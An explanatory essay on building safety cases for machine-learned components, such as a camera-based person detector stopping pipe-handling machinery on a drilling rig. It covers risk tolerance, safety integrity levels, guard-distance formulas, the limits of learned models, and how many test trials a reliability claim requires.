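# Safety cases for systems with machine-learned components: why no method is established and what risk managers need to consider

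## What a safety case is and where machine learning enters safety functions

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The company that builds or runs the system writes it, and a regulator or independent assessor usually checks it for flaws. (Engineers call the same kind of argument about another property, such as security, an assurance case.) Engineers have written safety cases for relays, valves and conventional software for decades, but no method is generally accepted for machine-learned components, whose behaviour is fitted to data by an algorithm rather than written as rules. Companies are nevertheless putting these components near dangerous machinery.

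On a drilling rig, for example, a pipe-handling machine picks up lengths of steel pipe, swings them across the drill floor and lines them up over the well. A camera covers the floor around the machine. Software trained to recognise people checks each image and stops the machine when somebody enters a marked zone.

### Hazard, risk and protection

The moving pipe is a hazard, a potential source of harm. A hazardous event, here a person standing in the zone while the machine moves, may lead to an accident if nothing intervenes. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, breaks risk down into what can go wrong, how often, and with what consequences.

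No machine is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context. The tolerable level for the same aircraft, for example, may differ between military and passenger service. According to Lundteigen, offshore oil and gas companies often accept the loss of a main safety function, such as the control room or the escape ways, no more than once in 10,000 years, and the limit is often ten times stricter for each single event that could cause such a loss. British practice adds the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). When a risk is neither unacceptable nor negligible, a company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than its benefit. Data about a component such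 as a camera cannot settle these decisions, because they depend on how much harm people will accept.

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or cause major damage. A safety function is meant to prevent or limit a hazardous event, for example by stopping the machine when somebody comes near. Engineers seldom rely on just one safety function. They combine protection layers, which are independent means of keeping a hazardous event from doing harm. On the drill floor, these might be a fence, the detector and the driller's emergency stop button.

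The risk reduction from combining protection layers depends mostly on their independence. Lundteigen gives the example of a tank in which the pressure rises too high once a year. An automatic shutdown fails one time in 100 and a mechanical relief valve one time in 10, so both fail together one time in 1,000, and the tank is left unprotected against high pressure once in 1,000 years. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if no single fault can disable both layers. If the detector and the emergency stop button cut the power through the same relay, a fault in that relay can disable both, so for that fault the drill floor has only one layer.

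### A safety case in miniature

A light curtain is a more conventional guard for such a machine. *Light Curtains light grids* (2020) describes the device as an emitter and a receiver with a protective field between them. When a body interrupts the light, a circuit stops the machine. A small safety case for this version would start from the top claim that the machine, with this curtain, is acceptably safe for the adults who work on this drill floor in normal operation.

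The argument then goes by way of the hazardous event. The pipe can strike a person only if that person gets into the zone while the machine is moving. The risk therefore stays tolerable if four smaller claims hold:

- Nobody can reach the moving pipe without crossing the curtain. The evidence is the layout drawings, the fences on the other sides and an inspection of the finished installation.
- The machine stops before the person gets to it. The evidence is a set of measured stopping times and a distance calculation.
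- The curtain and the stop circuit rarely fail in a dangerous way. The evidence is failure data, a certificate for the device and a check that the wiring meets the required grade.
- The crew keep all this in working order. The evidence is test records, a procedure for changes, and a check that the curtain does not obstruct the work so much that people want to bypass it.

The claim about stopping in time rests on a calculation. Keyence's *Introduction to Safety Standards*, a sensor maker's guide, gives the formula S = K × T + C from ISO 13855, the international standard on where to place such guards. S is the smallest permitted distance between the curtain and the danger. K is the person's approach speed, 1,600 millimetres per second for walking. T is the curtain's response time plus the machine's stopping time. C allows for how far a person can get past the beams before the curtain reacts,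 850 millimetres for a curtain meant to detect a body rather than a hand. If the curtain and machine together take half a second, the curtain must stand at least 1,600 × 0.5 + 850 = 1,650 millimetres from the pipe.

That number assumes that people walk. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of the standard, does not account for running, jumping or falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. A worker running at three metres per second covers 1,500 millimetres in the half second in which a walker covers 800, and by the same formula would need 2,350 millimetres of clearance. An honest author states this assumption and explains why it holds on this particular floor, perhaps because the approach is too short for anyone to pick up speed.

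People tend to skimp on the argument. A test report alone does not show that a machine is safe. Someone has to explain why a stopping time measured in a dry workshop supports a claim about a wet deck in January. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found this gap in a published framework for AI systems, which places evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect them.

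Engineers usually draw a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Rectangles hold the claims, or "goals", parallelograms hold the reasoning that splits a claim into smaller ones, and circles hold the evidence. Assumptions appear beside the elements that depend on them. Lines connect the top claim to the smaller claims and then to the evidence, so a reviewer can spot a branch that lacks evidence. A neat diagram can still present a bad argument. The official review of the 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod found this problem in the aircraft's safety case.

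### Origins, and the alternative of a checklist

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, as Feakins and colleagues recount. The offshore industry adopted it after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators submit a safety case for each installation, and British regulations soon required it. Rail, aviation and the car industry also adopted safety cases, as did healthcare and the managers of high-rise buildings more recently.

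The other way to certify a machine is to use a checklist. An inspector checks that the light curtain is of the right type, that its resolution suits the part of the body at risk and that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity is on file. If so, the machine passes. This is cheap and quick, and it works well for light curtains because the checklist draws on a great deal of practical experience, but it works much less well for technology that is newer than the checklist.

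Safety cases belong to a different style of regulation, in which the regulator sets the goal and the company chooses how to meet it, but must argue that its approach does so. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), of Norway's offshore safety regulator Havtil, describe a regime in which an operator that introduces something new, including AI, must be able to document that it achieves the same level of safety as before. Such a regime can allow a camera to be used where prescriptive rules mention only light curtains.

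This freedom lets a company write its case at the end, to justify decisions it has already taken. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues insist that the work should begin with the first design and continue until the system is scrapped, so that a newly discovered hazard can still change the design. In practice the two styles mix, and even the small case for the light curtain relies on a certificate for one of its claims.

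### How reliable a safety function has to be

"Rarely fail" needs a number. In many industries it comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, which sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). A higher level means that the function may fail less often and that its makers must develop it more rigorously. Lundteigen sets out the bands:

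| Level | Functions called on rarely: probability of failure on demand (PFD) | Functions called on often or working continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

These bands come from the 2010 edition, which still applies. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date of the next edition.

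*Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets the dividing line between the two columns at one demand a year. A shutdown valve may go years without being needed, so the relevant measure is its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. HSE explains elsewhere that this probability rises over time because a fault can stay hidden until something reveals it. Engineers therefore use an average, which depends on how often the crew test the valve.

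The person detector probably belongs in the right-hand column, because workers on a busy drill floor step over the line far more than once a year. If the risk analysis required SIL 2, the detector and everything between it and the brakes would together have to average fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation.

The required level depends on how far the current risk exceeds the tolerable risk. In another of Lundteigen's examples, a tank exceeds its design pressure once in five years, and the company tolerates this once in 10,000 years, so the safeguards must cut the frequency by a factor of 2,000. A single safety function with a PFD below 0.0005, which means SIL 3, would be enough. A function that fails one time in 100 would also be enough if combined with an independent layer that fails one time in 20. She adds that this leaves no margin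 for uncertainty or lack of knowledge.

The numbers mainly cover equipment that breaks. A mistake in the specification or design is present in every copy from the first day, and often nobody can put a failure rate on it. The standard handles such systematic faults through the development process instead, with stricter demands on programming languages, tools and checks as the SIL rises. A detector that misses people who crouch has this kind of fault, which is one reason the usual argument fits learned components badly.

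### What a learned component is, and where it can sit

To build the person detector, a team collects images from rig cameras and marks every worker in them. These marked images are the training data. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside a model, often millions of them, until the model's output matches the marks as closely as possible, and the fitted model goes to the rig. Nobody writes down what a person looks like at any stage. The National Academies call this supervised learning: the model learns a mapping from inputs to labels, such as "pedestrian", and applies it to new inputs. To test the model, the team runs it on a test set, which is a set of images kept out of the training, and counts the mistakes. The result measures performance on images like those in the test set, but not whether the cameras on the drill floor will keep producing such images.

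A component of this kind can advise a person, control the process or act as protection.

Most of the AI in Norway's offshore industry is advisory, according to Lootz and colleagues. A system similar to the person detector is already used this way on working rigs. *Computer Vision Approach to Line-of-Fire Risk Detection Advances Oilfield Safety*, from the *Journal of Petroleum Technology* (JPT), describes a system that uses machine learning to find people and pipes in live video. It logs a violation and raises a warning when somebody stands in the path of the pipe. JPT's *AI Eyes on the Rig* describes similar systems that run on a rig's existing security cameras and send alerts to a supervisor. According to that article, finding a person in the picture is the easy part, and most false alarms and misses arise afterwards, when the software has to work out whether the person is inside the red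 zone or whether a load is moving. In all these systems, the machine keeps going until a person intervenes, so a safety case would have to cover the person as well.

A component that controls the process determines what the equipment does from moment to moment. Lootz and colleagues give the example of automated drilling, where some systems have begun to take more direct control under human supervision. On the drill floor, such a component would be learned software that steers the pipe around people. Its errors endanger people unless a protection layer catches them, so risk analysts give control systems little credit for preventing accidents. In the method Lundteigen teaches, an analyst may assume at best that an ordinary control system fails to prevent the event one time in ten.

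In a protection role, the component itself triggers the stop. Industrial examples are harder to find. The nearest on a drill floor may be HaloGuard. JPT's *Transocean Deploys HaloGuard Safety System* reports that the rig contractor Transocean has linked wearable locating devices and a machine vision system to the controls that stop the machinery. Machine vision can be learned or hand-coded, so HaloGuard is a full example only if its vision part is learned and can trigger a stop without the wearable device. Automatic stopping does not require machine learning. Drilling Contractor (2022) describes a system that locates workers' electronic tags to within 10 centimetres and can halt the equipment when a tag enters a red zone. This system does not protect a person without a tag, so a camera is appealing because it does not require workers to wear anything.

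Turning an advisory detector into a protective one can technically require as little as a wire from the detector to the stop circuit. The model stays the same, but the claim about it changes completely, because the machine now stops without anyone having to notice an alert, and nobody compensates if the model misses a person. Part of the light-curtain argument still applies. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, assumes the same walking speed of 1,600 millimetres per second for three-dimensional detection zones, so the team can still calculate a distance in much the same way. But it can no longer assume that the device will react to a body, as a light curtain does when a body blocks its beam, because the model may not recognise a person in a camera image.

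A company considering that wire has three questions to answer. Why is a safety case for the camera so hard to build when the one for the light curtain fits on a page? What must the company's risk manager settle before a learned component becomes part of a safety function? Does automation with this technology make such systems safer?

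## Why the usual safety argument does not carry over to learned components

The software in a light curtain's controller might only have to cut the machine's power within 20 milliseconds of any beam going dark. An engineer who claims that this program works relies on five things. The requirement covers every possible input, since a beam is either lit or dark. The engineer can point to the lines of code that implement the requirement. A colleague can read those lines and judge whether they are right. A few well-chosen tests also show how the program handles the inputs between those tested. And the program running next year will be the same one that passed the tests.

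When the person-detecting camera replaces the curtain, each of these links in the argument fails or becomes much weaker, even if the detector is very accurate.

### Five links in the argument

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) argues that the right output cannot be specified for every input in any but the most trivial uses of machine learning. A requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" leaves open what counts as a pedestrian, from how far away, how much of the body may be hidden, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate before it does something dangerous. Even a team that settles all of these questions can still lack a rule for recognizing a person from pixel values. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the same Fraunhofer institute in Munich, describes a pedestrian as an "emergent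 phenomenon" at the level of pixels. The training images stand in for the missing specification, so any gap in them is a gap in the specification that a reviewer cannot find by reading a requirements document.

Without a written rule, there is also little to trace. An auditor of the light curtain's program can ask which lines enforce the 20-millisecond limit and which requirement a given line serves. In a trained model, millions of numbers jointly produce every answer, and engineers can't normally identify the ones that deal with crouching workers. Changes are therefore harder to check. A team that repairs one branch of a conventional program can often show that the other branches are unaffected, but retraining the detector on extra images of crouching workers can shift all of its numbers, so the old test results for standing workers provide little evidence about the retrained model.

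Reading the design does not help a reviewer much either. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, note that deep neural networks are so complex that people struggle to predict how they will react when the data change. Some tools explain a model's output afterwards, but the explanation is not the rule the model applies, so checking it does not check the model. Varshney and Alemzadeh would prefer engineers to choose models that people can read and to leave out input features with no causal link to the outcome, even if this lowers measured accuracy. That is realistic for a model with a dozen sensor readings as inputs, but much less so for one that takes camera images, because no single pixel has a meaning that a reviewer could approve or reject.

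Engineers who test software assume, though they seldom say so, that a program that behaves correctly at one input will also behave correctly at inputs very close to it. Conventional software also violates this assumption at thresholds, but the thresholds are visible in the code and testers deliberately try both sides of them. In a learned classifier, nobody knows where the boundaries are. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, review attempts to prove that a classifier behaves consistently at nearby inputs, a property researchers call pointwise robustness. A classifier f is robust at an input x if f(y) = f(x) for every y in a small neighbourhood η of x. For the detector, x might be one image of a worker, and η all images that differ from it by slight noise or a small change in brightness.

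Bloomfield and colleagues are unimpressed by such proofs. The size of the neighbourhood is arbitrary, because the usual mathematical distance between two images is a poor guide to whether they look alike to a human. A proof at x also covers only inputs near x, and nobody can list in advance the images that the camera will take. They also note that an attacker doesn't need invisible noise when covering up a stop sign is enough. On a drill floor, mud on the lens could have the same effect without any attacker.

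The last link is stability after release. A frozen model's performance can still fall when its surroundings change, for example when the contractor issues new overalls, a floodlight fails or winter comes. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data the team used to train or test the model and the data it receives in use. Teams respond by retraining the model, which replaces the component that the safety case describes. *AssuranceOps* (2026), from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, warns of a gap that grows between such a system and its assurance case until the case no longer supports confidence in the running system. A company can preserve part of this link by keeping the model frozen and repeating the tests before every planned update, but known weaknesses then stay in service for longer.

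### Correct code that performs badly

IEC 61508 handles software faults through the development process, with tables of measures for each safety integrity level (SIL). Could these tables be applied to learned components, either as they are or with rows added for machine learning?

The existing rows in the table do little because they address a different problem. Burton distinguishes faults from insufficiencies. A fault is a software mistake or hardware breakdown, such as a division by zero or a damaged memory chip. An insufficiency is a limit on how well a correctly built component does its task. Suppose the detector misses workers in orange rain gear because few training images showed them. This can happen even if the training code is flawless, the processor works and every measure in the table is in place. Measures against programming mistakes improve the software that trains and runs the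 model, but they do not make the detector recognize these workers.

Precautions against ordinary coding errors are still worth taking. Bloomfield and colleagues looked for such errors in YOLO, a widely used open-source vision program, with tools that check source code without running it. They found files that the program opened and never closed, possible divisions by zero, and many places where it did not check whether returned data was valid, which could load wrong but plausible numbers into the model. A detector with such numbers might run normally but recognise people less well, so a coding fault could be mistaken for an insufficiency in the model.

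*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes a problem with adding rows for machine learning to the standards' tables of measures. A SIL 3 measure for learned components ought to be about as effective as the SIL 3 measures for ordinary code, but nobody has said how effective those are. The SIL probability targets do not apply to software faults, and the standards give no other way to judge success against them, so a committee would have no stated level of effectiveness for the new measures to match.

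Learned components would mostly miss the probability targets if these were applied anyway. Adler and Klaes put the misclassification rate for common tasks at between one in ten and one in 1,000, even after a team has taken many of the usual precautions. On the scale for functions that are rarely called on, a rate of one in 1,000 reaches SIL 2, while one in ten does not reach SIL 1.

That comparison is rough because the rates date from 2022 and refer to single classifications. A person crossing the zone appears in dozens of images, and the detector may need to recognise them in only a few of these to react in time. But the misses are not independent. A detector that misses a person in rain gear in one image will probably miss them in the next twenty, so multiplying the rates, as one would for two separate protection layers, greatly underestimates the risk.

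Like other checklists, the tables also rely on an unwritten assumption, in this case that safety functions are simple. That assumption is false for a function that has to interpret a complicated scene before it acts. Adler and Klaes conclude that the team should use an assurance case to argue, for each system, why the measures it chose are enough.

### Average error and harm

Training makes one number as small as possible. Varshney and Alemzadeh write it as

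R = (1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here m is the number of training examples, h(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, and yᵢ is the correct answer. The loss, L, measures how far apart the two answers are. The formula averages the loss over the examples, and none of its terms represents injury.

An example with invented figures shows what can go wrong. Two detectors are each tested on 10,000 images of a worker in the zone. The worker stands upright near the edge in 9,800 images and crouches beside the pipe in the other 200. Suppose that missing an upright worker leads to an injury one time in 1,000, because most people see the pipe coming and step back, and that missing a crouching worker leads to an injury one time in ten.

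| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Upright workers missed (of 9,800) | 98 | 49 |
| Crouching workers missed (of 200) | 4 | 40 |
| Average error | 1.02% | 0.89% |
| Expected injuries | 0.5 | 4.0 |

Anyone who selects by average error picks detector B, which would injure about eight times as many people.

A team that knows about the crouching workers can fix this by weighting each of those misses more heavily in the loss. But Varshney and Alemzadeh define safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty when the possible outcomes are bad enough to count as harm. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lacking knowledge that people could in principle obtain. Heavier weights reduce the risk but not the epistemic uncertainty.

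Uncertainty about a learned component can arise in several ways. The training images may not come from the same distribution as the scenes on the drill floor, and the team may have no way to find out what the real distribution is. Even if the images come from the right distribution, some situations may be so rare that the training set has no example of them. The model still gives an answer in those situations, and that answer depends entirely on its "inductive bias", the assumptions built into the type of model.

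Even a model with the lowest possible average error may do badly in a small number of real cases. If detector A misses 2 percent of crouching workers, independently each time, and each rig has ten such encounters in a year, then nearly one rig in five will have at least one miss. Those rigs will have a miss rate of 10 percent or more for the year, even though the expected average over all rigs is 2 percent.

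Engineers can give a model a "reject option", which lets it withhold a decision so that a human takes over. It usually does this when an input lies close to the decision boundary, the dividing line between "person" and "no person". Varshney and Alemzadeh accept this approach where training examples are plentiful. Where there are none, the boundary's position is more or less arbitrary, so the distance from it means little and the model can be wrong with high confidence. They therefore recommend sending every rare combination of features to a human. When the system has only milliseconds to react, no human can step in, and it has to stop by itself in some reasonable way, like a train with a dead man's switch. On a drill floor, this could mean that the machine stops for every unfamiliar object, including harmless ones such as a tarpaulin.

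### Events that are missing from the data

*AI + Safety*, a position paper from DNV (Agrell, Hafver and colleagues, 2018), argues that methods that learn from data are weakest where mistakes do the most harm. Severe accidents are uncommon in high-risk industries, so companies have few data about them. The paper adds that an accuracy of 99 percent might mean nothing if errors in the remaining 1 percent have severe consequences.

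Golf illustrates how a model fitted to data can fail when conditions change. A professional tournament produces about 8,500 shots, not counting putts, and a model fitted to them could give sound advice on which club to use next. On the moon the same advice would be wrong. There is almost no air, so backspin no longer affects the flight, and the club that sends the ball up most steeply also sends it farthest. The pitching wedge, the shortest-hitting club on Earth, becomes the longest. More shots on Earth would not reveal this, but it follows directly from the ball's equation of motion.

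Their other example is the Mercedes-Benz A-Class. In 1997 a Swedish magazine found that the new car could roll over in an evasive manoeuvre at fairly low speed, and Mercedes recalled the cars and suspended sales for three months. Agrell and colleagues argue that a simple calculation could have revealed the danger before anyone built the car. The calculation requires no record of past roll-overs. A car with its centre of mass at height h and a wheelbase of half-width b tips in a turn of radius r once its speed passes √(g × r × b / h), unless the tyres slide first.

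They advise using data for everyday variation and physical or causal models for conditions that nobody has observed. Engineers can simulate severe scenarios in advance and fit a fast approximation to the results, since the simulations are often too slow to run during an emergency. The approximation should report its own uncertainty and obey known limits, such as a maximum value for a quantity. Training should also penalize errors with grave consequences more heavily, which is the same fix as for the crouching workers.

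Agrell and colleagues limit this advice to problems for which causal knowledge is available, at least in principle. This is a serious restriction for the person detector. Engineers can use physics to calculate the swing of the pipe and the stopping distance, but they have no equation for what a crouching man in wet overalls looks like. The missing images have to come from staged scenes or simulation, and somebody then has to argue that these resemble real scenes.

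In 2018 DNV mainly asked for better models. Its March 2026 paper, *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, mainly asks for a better argument around them. The announcement of the paper (DNV, 2026) lists four foundations: a model of the whole system including its people and surroundings, a risk model that divides the system into manageable parts, structured arguments that link claims to evidence, and assurance throughout the system's use. DNV thinks the methods already exist but need to be joined to "MLOps", the routines teams use to retrain, release and monitor models. Agrell, who now directs DNV's programme on AI assurance, says that trustworthy AI "does not require us to start from zero". DNV sells assurance, so it has a commercial reason to say both that the problem is serious and that it can be managed.

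Severe cases remain scarce. In its introduction to the article *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV (2026) warns that standard tests can spend most of their budget on uneventful scenarios and still reveal very little about how likely failure is. Continuous monitoring can detect drift, which shows in everyday data, but it provides no information about a catastrophe that has not happened yet.

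### Burton's causal model

Burton's paper offers a common form for these separate complaints. He adapts an older model of dependability, in which a fault leads to an error and the error to a failure. On the drill floor his version might run as follows:

1. The training set holds few images of workers in rain gear at night. This is the cause.
2. The model recognises such workers poorly, which is the insufficiency.
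3. A worker in rain gear enters the zone on a night shift, which is the triggering condition.
4. The model's output is "no person", an error.
5. The processing that follows, perhaps a plausibility check, does not catch the error, and the pipe keeps moving. This is the failure.

The chain is useful because an engineer can intervene at each step. Training on more images of rain gear addresses the cause, and targeted tests measure the size of the insufficiency. Better floodlights make the triggering condition rarer, and a second sensor may stop the error from becoming a failure.

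Burton replaces the impossible specification with a safety contract, which requires that for every input i, if the assumptions A(i) hold, the guarantee G(i, M(i)) must hold for the system's output M(i). The assumptions might be a clean lens and a minimum level of light. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that can find a worker only if body heat shows through the clothing. Somebody then has to control what the crew wear, and the safety case should cover that duty as well as the camera.

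No team can prove the contract for every possible image. Burton therefore requires the guarantee to hold with at least an agreed probability for inputs that meet the assumptions. This probability depends on how often each situation occurs in reality, which nobody fully knows for a complex environment. A test measures only the failure rate among the test images. If the detector misses 0.1 percent of workers in dry weather and 1 percent in rain, and one test image in ten shows rain, the measured rate is 0.19 percent. On a rig where it rains half the time, the true rate is 0.55 percent, nearly three times as high.

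Burton concludes that a measured failure rate will usually need to be combined with evidence about particular weaknesses of the model and about how well later processing catches its errors. He also expects many applications to lack a convincing safety argument until the company narrows the conditions of use or accepts that the function will be available less often.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* is about doubt in the safety argument itself. This doubt can arise from the environment, what the sensors observe and the technical system, and it has four levels. The lowest is chance, such as whether glare hits the lens. The second is uncertainty about a probability, which a statistical confidence interval can express. The third is uncertainty about whether the evidence is complete. At the highest level, people have to rely on judgement because they don't understand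 the structure of the situation well enough to put any reliable number on the uncertainty.

These levels help a reviewer spot false precision. Another million test images will narrow the confidence interval, but if they come from the same cameras on the same summer days, they will not improve completeness. A safety case can therefore report a very tight interval around a number that does not apply to the rig in January.

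The 2023 paper reports that the industry has not agreed on which methods are sufficient to evaluate a learned function in a safety-critical setting, and that there is still debate about whether anyone can make a convincing argument for something as complex as camera-based obstacle detection. It cites a safety case that it considers convincing, which Burton and others built for a simple learned function whose environment and model they could describe with high certainty. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), written for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, addresses harder systems. It looks for ways to give autonomous AI-based systems the same level of integrity as conventional ones and traces the remaining gaps to uncertainty in the assurance argument. It claims only that its proposed extensions to conventional methods,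 in combination, "may go some way" to reducing those gaps.

### How much of the established process survives

McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that autonomous systems still need traditional safety engineering, such as finding hazards and removing single points of failure. They note that driverless trains such as London's Docklands Light Railway have good safety records, but run in a controlled environment, with barriers around the track and signals to separate the trains. They think the fundamental difficulty with newer systems is that a machine makes decisions without a human's understanding of the context, and that the second difficulty is the use of machine learning.

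One proposal would keep the existing safety process and add two analyses. The first covers ways the system could misperceive its surroundings, and the second covers ways it could make bad decisions even if it perceived them perfectly. A separate method, AMLAS, deals with the learned components.

Much of this is persuasive for the drill floor. The distance calculation and the work on the fence and the stop relay stay much the same when a camera replaces the curtain. A fairly weak claim about the camera may also be enough if other layers are strong and independent of it. Bloomfield and colleagues were more doubtful about this in 2019, writing that nobody yet knew whether diversity and defence in depth, the traditional ways to rely less on a single component, were practicable for systems based on machine learning. Two detectors trained on similar images may well miss the same people.

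McDermid and Burton disagree less than their emphasis suggests. They wrote a paper together in 2020 on gaps in the assurance of autonomous systems, and Burton also starts from established principles of safety engineering. McDermid and colleagues concede that the usual model of faults, errors and failures needs reconsidering for machine learning. On either account, the hazard analysis still applies, but the argument about the learned component needs new work. McDermid and colleagues also admit that their approach, like the standards, is not precise about the level of evidence a safety case requires, so a team could follow every step and still not know how many images of crouching workers are enough.

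## How much testing a safety claim requires

Engineers have not agreed on how many images of crouching workers make a safety case convincing. They can, however, use statistics to answer the narrower question of how many times the detector must work without a miss before a team can claim, with a stated level of confidence, that it misses people less often than a stated limit.

### Counting trials

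A trial is one occasion when the detector has to act, which here means one person entering the zone. The camera may take forty images of that person, but they count as one trial because they all show the same overalls in the same light.

Let p be the highest miss rate the team will accept. A detector that misses at exactly this rate gets through one trial with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For confidence C, the team picks n large enough that such a detector would rarely get through them all:

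(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, so n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, n is about 3/p. If the detector misses one person during the test, the team has to add the probability of exactly one miss, n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left-hand side, which raises n to about 4.7/p.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
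| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

The three limits are the upper edges of SIL 1, SIL 2 and SIL 3 for a safety function that rarely has to act.

A good detector can still fail such a test. One with a true miss rate of one person in 1,000 has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 299 trials, so a team that wants to claim a miss rate of one in 100 should plan for more than the minimum number of trials. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means an inadequate system would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the detector is good enough.

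On a busy drill floor, SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The same formula, with hours in place of trials, gives about 3 million hours of testing without a failure. That would take 340 years with one detector, or 3.4 years with detectors on 100 rigs.

Staging the entries is quicker. If people enter the zone once a day on average while the pipe is moving, one missed person per million hours is one miss in about 42,000 entries, and the team needs about 125,000 trials without a miss. At one trial every two minutes, day and night, that takes roughly six months. If people enter once an hour, the team needs 3 million trials, which take more than 11 years.

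### Failure rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, found the same relationship for software in general. Engineers can measure even a very low failure rate if the system seldom receives an input and each test is fast. But a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and engineers can do little to reduce that rate. Suppose the highest acceptable probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is 10⁻⁹. The mean time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours, and engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

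Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program is likely to keep running without failure. If someone has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failing and knows nothing else about it, they should put the probability of another t hours without failure at t₀ / (t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more, and an even chance of lasting a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free operation first.

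Finding and fixing faults during testing improves reliability too slowly to meet very demanding targets. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing raised the mean time to failure less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that rarely cause failures remain. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to another program's failures and calculated that its developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

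IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

The best-known use of the formula is for driverless cars. In 2013 American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Using that rate, Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is below the human rate. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, and 96 people would die during the test. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few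 million miles could be enough for a claim about injuries. A fleet that carries passengers collects miles much faster than 100 test cars, but it exposes the public to risk while there is still little evidence of its safety.

The lowest failure rate that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it. Other authors often cite Littlewood and Strigini for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, deny that they ever set one. A drilling contractor can afford several thousand staged entries, so it can demonstrate a rate of one miss in 1,000, provided that the trials meet the formula's assumptions.

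### What the trials have to be like

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the trials are independent. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) call this assumption "only approximate, at best" for a classifier that makes successive decisions in a moving car. On the drill floor, a team might stage 300 entries over 30 days, ten a day. If the day's light and weather determine whether the detector works, it will catch all ten entries that day or miss all ten. The team then has 30 independent trials rather than 300, which support a claim of one miss in ten instead of one in 100.

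*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes the assumption that test results are independent by adding a second unknown, the probability that the software fails again right after a failure. The assessor must also state how confident they are that failures cluster in this way.

Trials must also include each condition about as often as it occurs in real use. Suppose that one real entry in 100 involves somebody crouching in the rain, and that the detector misses half of these people. The true miss rate is then at least one in 200. A test crew that only walks upright through the zone on dry days could complete 2,995 trials without a miss and claim a miss rate of one in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding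 an environment is. Machine learning theory does not solve this problem. The National Academies point out that it has traditionally assumed a single, unchanging distribution of inputs, and that the resulting algorithms break down when the distribution changes.

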